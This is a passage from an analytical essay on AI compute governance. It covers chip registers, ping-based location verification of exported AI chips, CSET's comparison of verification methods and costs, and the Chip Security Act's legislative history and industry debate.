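A government that knows where all the chips are could seize them, pressure a company that had displeased it, or favor a friendly one when electricity or permits were scarce. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help an authoritarian government. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of one to ten people, and that the treaty would prevent this. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is close. It also doesn't justify the risk for a country that wants a register for an ordinary reason such as export control.

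Proposals to keep the register narrow are more convincing. Shavit would leave out personal computers and gaming GPUs, since monitoring those would mean watching private citizens. Baker and colleagues would oversee only large-scale computing. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves, so that no single government could switch the chips off.

A legislature could add ordinary safeguards to a national register, such as requiring a court order for uses the law doesn't list, requiring a log of every search an official makes, and letting the register lapse after five years unless lawmakers renew it. These safeguards would work about as well as the country's courts do. In a country with weak courts, the government could probably demand the same information from data centers there without a register, although collecting it would take longer.

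## Could chips report where they are?

A regulator could remotely check roughly where many recent AI chips are, as long as the chips are switched on and connected to a network. The check could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company was not in China, but it usually could not show which Malaysian data center the chip was in. Without such checks, a register of chips would have to rely on owners' statements and occasional inspections to establish where chips are.

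Sales records are a poor substitute. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore in its 2025 fiscal year, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no clear answer, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

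### From reply time to distance

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

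A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 0.010 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers from the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 20 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. For a server in Bangkok, the limit would be about 8 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is a little over 800 kilometers away.

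The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives the example of a network that takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, six times as long as light in a straight fiber. A chip 100 kilometers away would then take 6 milliseconds to answer, and the response time would show only that the chip was within 600 kilometers. Every millisecond the chip takes to produce the signature adds another 100 kilometers to the maximum.

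A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Regulators would need servers fairly close to where they expect the chips to be. They could also combine results from several servers, since the chip has to be inside every server's circle. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes measuring response times to three Google servers and says the replies also need authentication.

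GPS is more precise than measuring delays. But its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that set out the idea of using delays to locate chips, concluded that delay measurements would be harder to falsify than GPS and precise enough for export controls. It also recommended combining the checks with a central register of chips.

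The newsletter Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100s, with rented Google cloud servers as the landmarks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. But a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show how well the method would work across millions of chips, some of them held by people who want it to fail.

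### What CSET compared

CSET's September 2026 report, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough public comparison of the options. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise said in an interview that only two methods currently meet all four criteria (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
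|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory tools | Software lists the chips on a site | No |
| GPS | Satellite signals give a position | No |
| Network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Ping-based verification | Reply times limit the distance | Yes |

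The rejected methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. This counts against Shavit's suggestion that owners could send randomly selected chips to a neutral site, at least as a check on smuggling.

To compare the two remaining methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than server-based checks in any scenario. This result depends on the ranges the researchers chose for their assumptions, but probably not on any single assumption. Inspectors have to travel and look at chips one at a time, while a server can test every connected chip as often as the regulator likes. CSET would still keep inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

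CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first let companies choose their own method, and mandate specific methods only after a testing period. One body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

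The recommendation about intended locations matters most for counting chips. A reply from a chip in Malaysia is suspicious only if the chip should be somewhere else, such as Singapore, so somebody has to keep an up-to-date list of chips and their approved destinations, which would in effect be a register of exported chips.

### What it would cost

CSET calls the cost of a ping-based system "feasible but non-trivial". According to earlier IAPS estimates reported by Transformer, the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Rented cloud servers might be cheaper.

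The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would also need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the bill that would require these checks. At an average of $240,000 each per year, they would cost $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress.

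Following up on failed checks could take much more work, because chips stop responding for many innocent reasons. Meta's experience while training Llama 3 suggests a fault rate of about 8% a year. At that rate, a million exported chips would have about 220 faults a day. If smugglers diverted 1% of the chips over a year, or about 27 a day, faults would outnumber diverted chips by eight to one. Owners would repair many faulty chips quickly, and a regulator could give them time to do so before opening a case. It could also look for patterns. Eight chips that stop responding together may be in a broken server, while 5,000 that stop responding during a change of ownership would justify an inspection.

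### Where the checks fall short

A ping can't locate a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that ping-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse, which is when many diversions happen. A lack of response from Megaspeed's missing GPUs would not have settled the dispute over whether they were in storage, because it would have been consistent with both sides' accounts.

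The checks also work only if the keys inside the chips stay secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

CSET says location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, but it still expects the checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. This assessment seems fair, since keeping chips offline or tampering with them means more work and risk for smugglers, but even a perfect record of replies would not locate the chips that did not reply.

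### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version the same month. The bill would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

Lawmakers have since made the bill more flexible and lengthened its deadlines. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website listed periodic on-site audits among the acceptable security mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the new version's deadlines with those of the original.

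| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion to BIS | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

Under the March text, a company could comply through on-site audits, legal attestations or ping-based checks, depending on what the Commerce Department accepted. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, the company would have to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. It would also have to report evidence of tampering.

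BIS would thus receive reports only on chips that failed their checks. If a vendor exported a million chips and 2,000 failed, BIS would receive reports on those 2,000 and could not work out from them how many the vendor had exported. Two other provisions could give it more information. Rehman points out that the March text would let the Commerce Department log where each exported chip is and who uses it. The Congressional Budget Office found that companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing a license would have to give the department information on request.

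Companies may not even have to report failures. In June 2026, an amendment offered for the annual defense bill and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) changed the wording so that the final rule "may include" a duty to report them. If that wording became law, the Commerce Department could require location checks without requiring companies to report failures.

The House passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on December 3, the day Huang testified. The negotiated text came out five days later. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk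 försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

On December 9, the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it. McGuire expected the chip measures to pass by the end of the year. In describing the tracking provisions, Shepardson and Freifeld do not say whether companies must report failed checks to BIS. Whether companies must report them matters more to how much the government learns about where chips are than the choice of technology does.

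### The sponsors and the industry

The sponsors' main argument is about security. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that "if we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that China's military won't get them. The sponsors also make a commercial argument. According to the original House text, published by the House Select Committee on China, better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries.

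*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the bill's supporters in the industry expect faster export approvals and access to new markets. This is plausible, since chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now generally need a license, and an exporter that could show where its earlier shipments were would have a stronger application. But the bill doesn't guarantee faster approvals, and the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more licenses if the bill passes.

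The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the mandate. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

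Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia took a different view in private. He said that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account isn't neutral.

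Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software supports Foster's account. It lets data-center operators monitor their GPUs and can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that Blackwell chips are better suited to this than older ones because they have more features for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software. Nvidia was also examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

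The basic technology therefore looks feasible, at least for newer chips, but nobody has run such a system against determined smugglers on millions of chips. Nvidia's software doesn't provide that test, because customers choose whether to install it and a smuggler has no reason to. Nvidia also runs the servers, which creates a conflict of interest because it earns money from the sales that the checks might call into question. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would avoid that conflict.

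### The dispute over back doors

China's government sees location checks as a security threat. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). When US lawmakers moved the three chip measures toward the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

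Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued against adding any. A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn a chip off remotely. Either could become a target for hackers. Nvidia also worries that customers abroad will stop trusting its products, according to Transformer.

The bill's supporters reply that a location check needs neither feature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A ping also reveals only that a particular chip is running and roughly where it is, not what data it is processing.

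The supporters are right on the technical point, but their reply leaves some grounds for suspicion. A clause saying that the law requires no kill switch doesn't forbid a company to build one. A foreign buyer also can't easily confirm that a firmware update does only what its maker says. Publishing the code and letting outside experts examine it would help. So would having a third party that buyers trust run the servers, though the United States and China might struggle to agree on who that should be.

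Even a location check used only for its stated purpose would reveal some information. Nvidia can legally sell H200s to China under license. If those chips had to answer regular pings, whoever ran the server sending the pings could see how many were running in China, which Beijing might prefer to keep secret.

It is unclear how many customers would leave because of this. Huawei is the obvious alternative for a buyer that distrusts American chips, but it makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and they are slower. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may dislike the pings but have nowhere else to get enough computing power for its data center. This could change as Chinese production grows.

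### Is the bill too slow?

Rehman, a blogger who wants stricter controls on AI, argues that the March text allows far too much time. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, companies might not need any security mechanism until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, if at all.

If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the stock in December 2027 will have shipped in the previous 12 months. The March text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect, so it apparently would not cover chips that had already reached their destination and stayed there.

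Whether a faster start is realistic depends on the mechanism. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, but that IAPS thought a location system using the existing keys could take as little as six months. The one-year deadline looks generous for a software check on Blackwell chips, while a four-year wait for new hardware is closer to a normal design cycle. Testing several methods before mandating one, as CSET advises, would also take time. The deadlines are maximums, so the Commerce Department could move faster.

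Rehman also objects that the on-site audits need only be "periodic". That would allow audits on a predictable schedule, which owners could prepare for. The Commerce Department could fix this by writing rules that require audits at short notice. If it accepted annual audits on a fixed date, or a company's own attestation, the law would add little to what exporters already promise.

### What a location leaves out

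Location checks would not give the government a count of the world's chips. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would miss chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute goes, and chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Rehman would make the optional record of exported chips mandatory, partly because negotiators could use it to verify a later treaty. That record would be a useful start, but a treaty would also need to cover American data centers and Chinese chips. A country that wanted to hide chips from inspectors could leave them off the network that answers the pings.

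The checks are also too imprecise to confirm most declared addresses. A server would need a reply within half a millisecond to show that a chip was within 50 kilometers. On the slower network in the earlier example, the server would have to be within about 8 kilometers of the chip to get a reply that fast. Operators could put a trusted server inside each large data center, but somebody would then have to make sure the server stayed there.

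A signed reply identifies the chip but not its owner. If a Malaysian company sold its servers to a Chinese firm's local subsidiary and left them in the same building, the replies would not change. The sale might still need a license, because US controls also apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Officials would have to learn of the sale from sales records, corporate filings or a register to which both sides had to report.

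The replies also would not show who was using the chip. IAPS treats verifying the location, the user and the use as three separate tasks. A company in Shanghai can rent a GPU in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, and every ping will correctly place the GPU in Johor. Officials would need information from the cloud company to identify the customer, as they do under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. The December defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.
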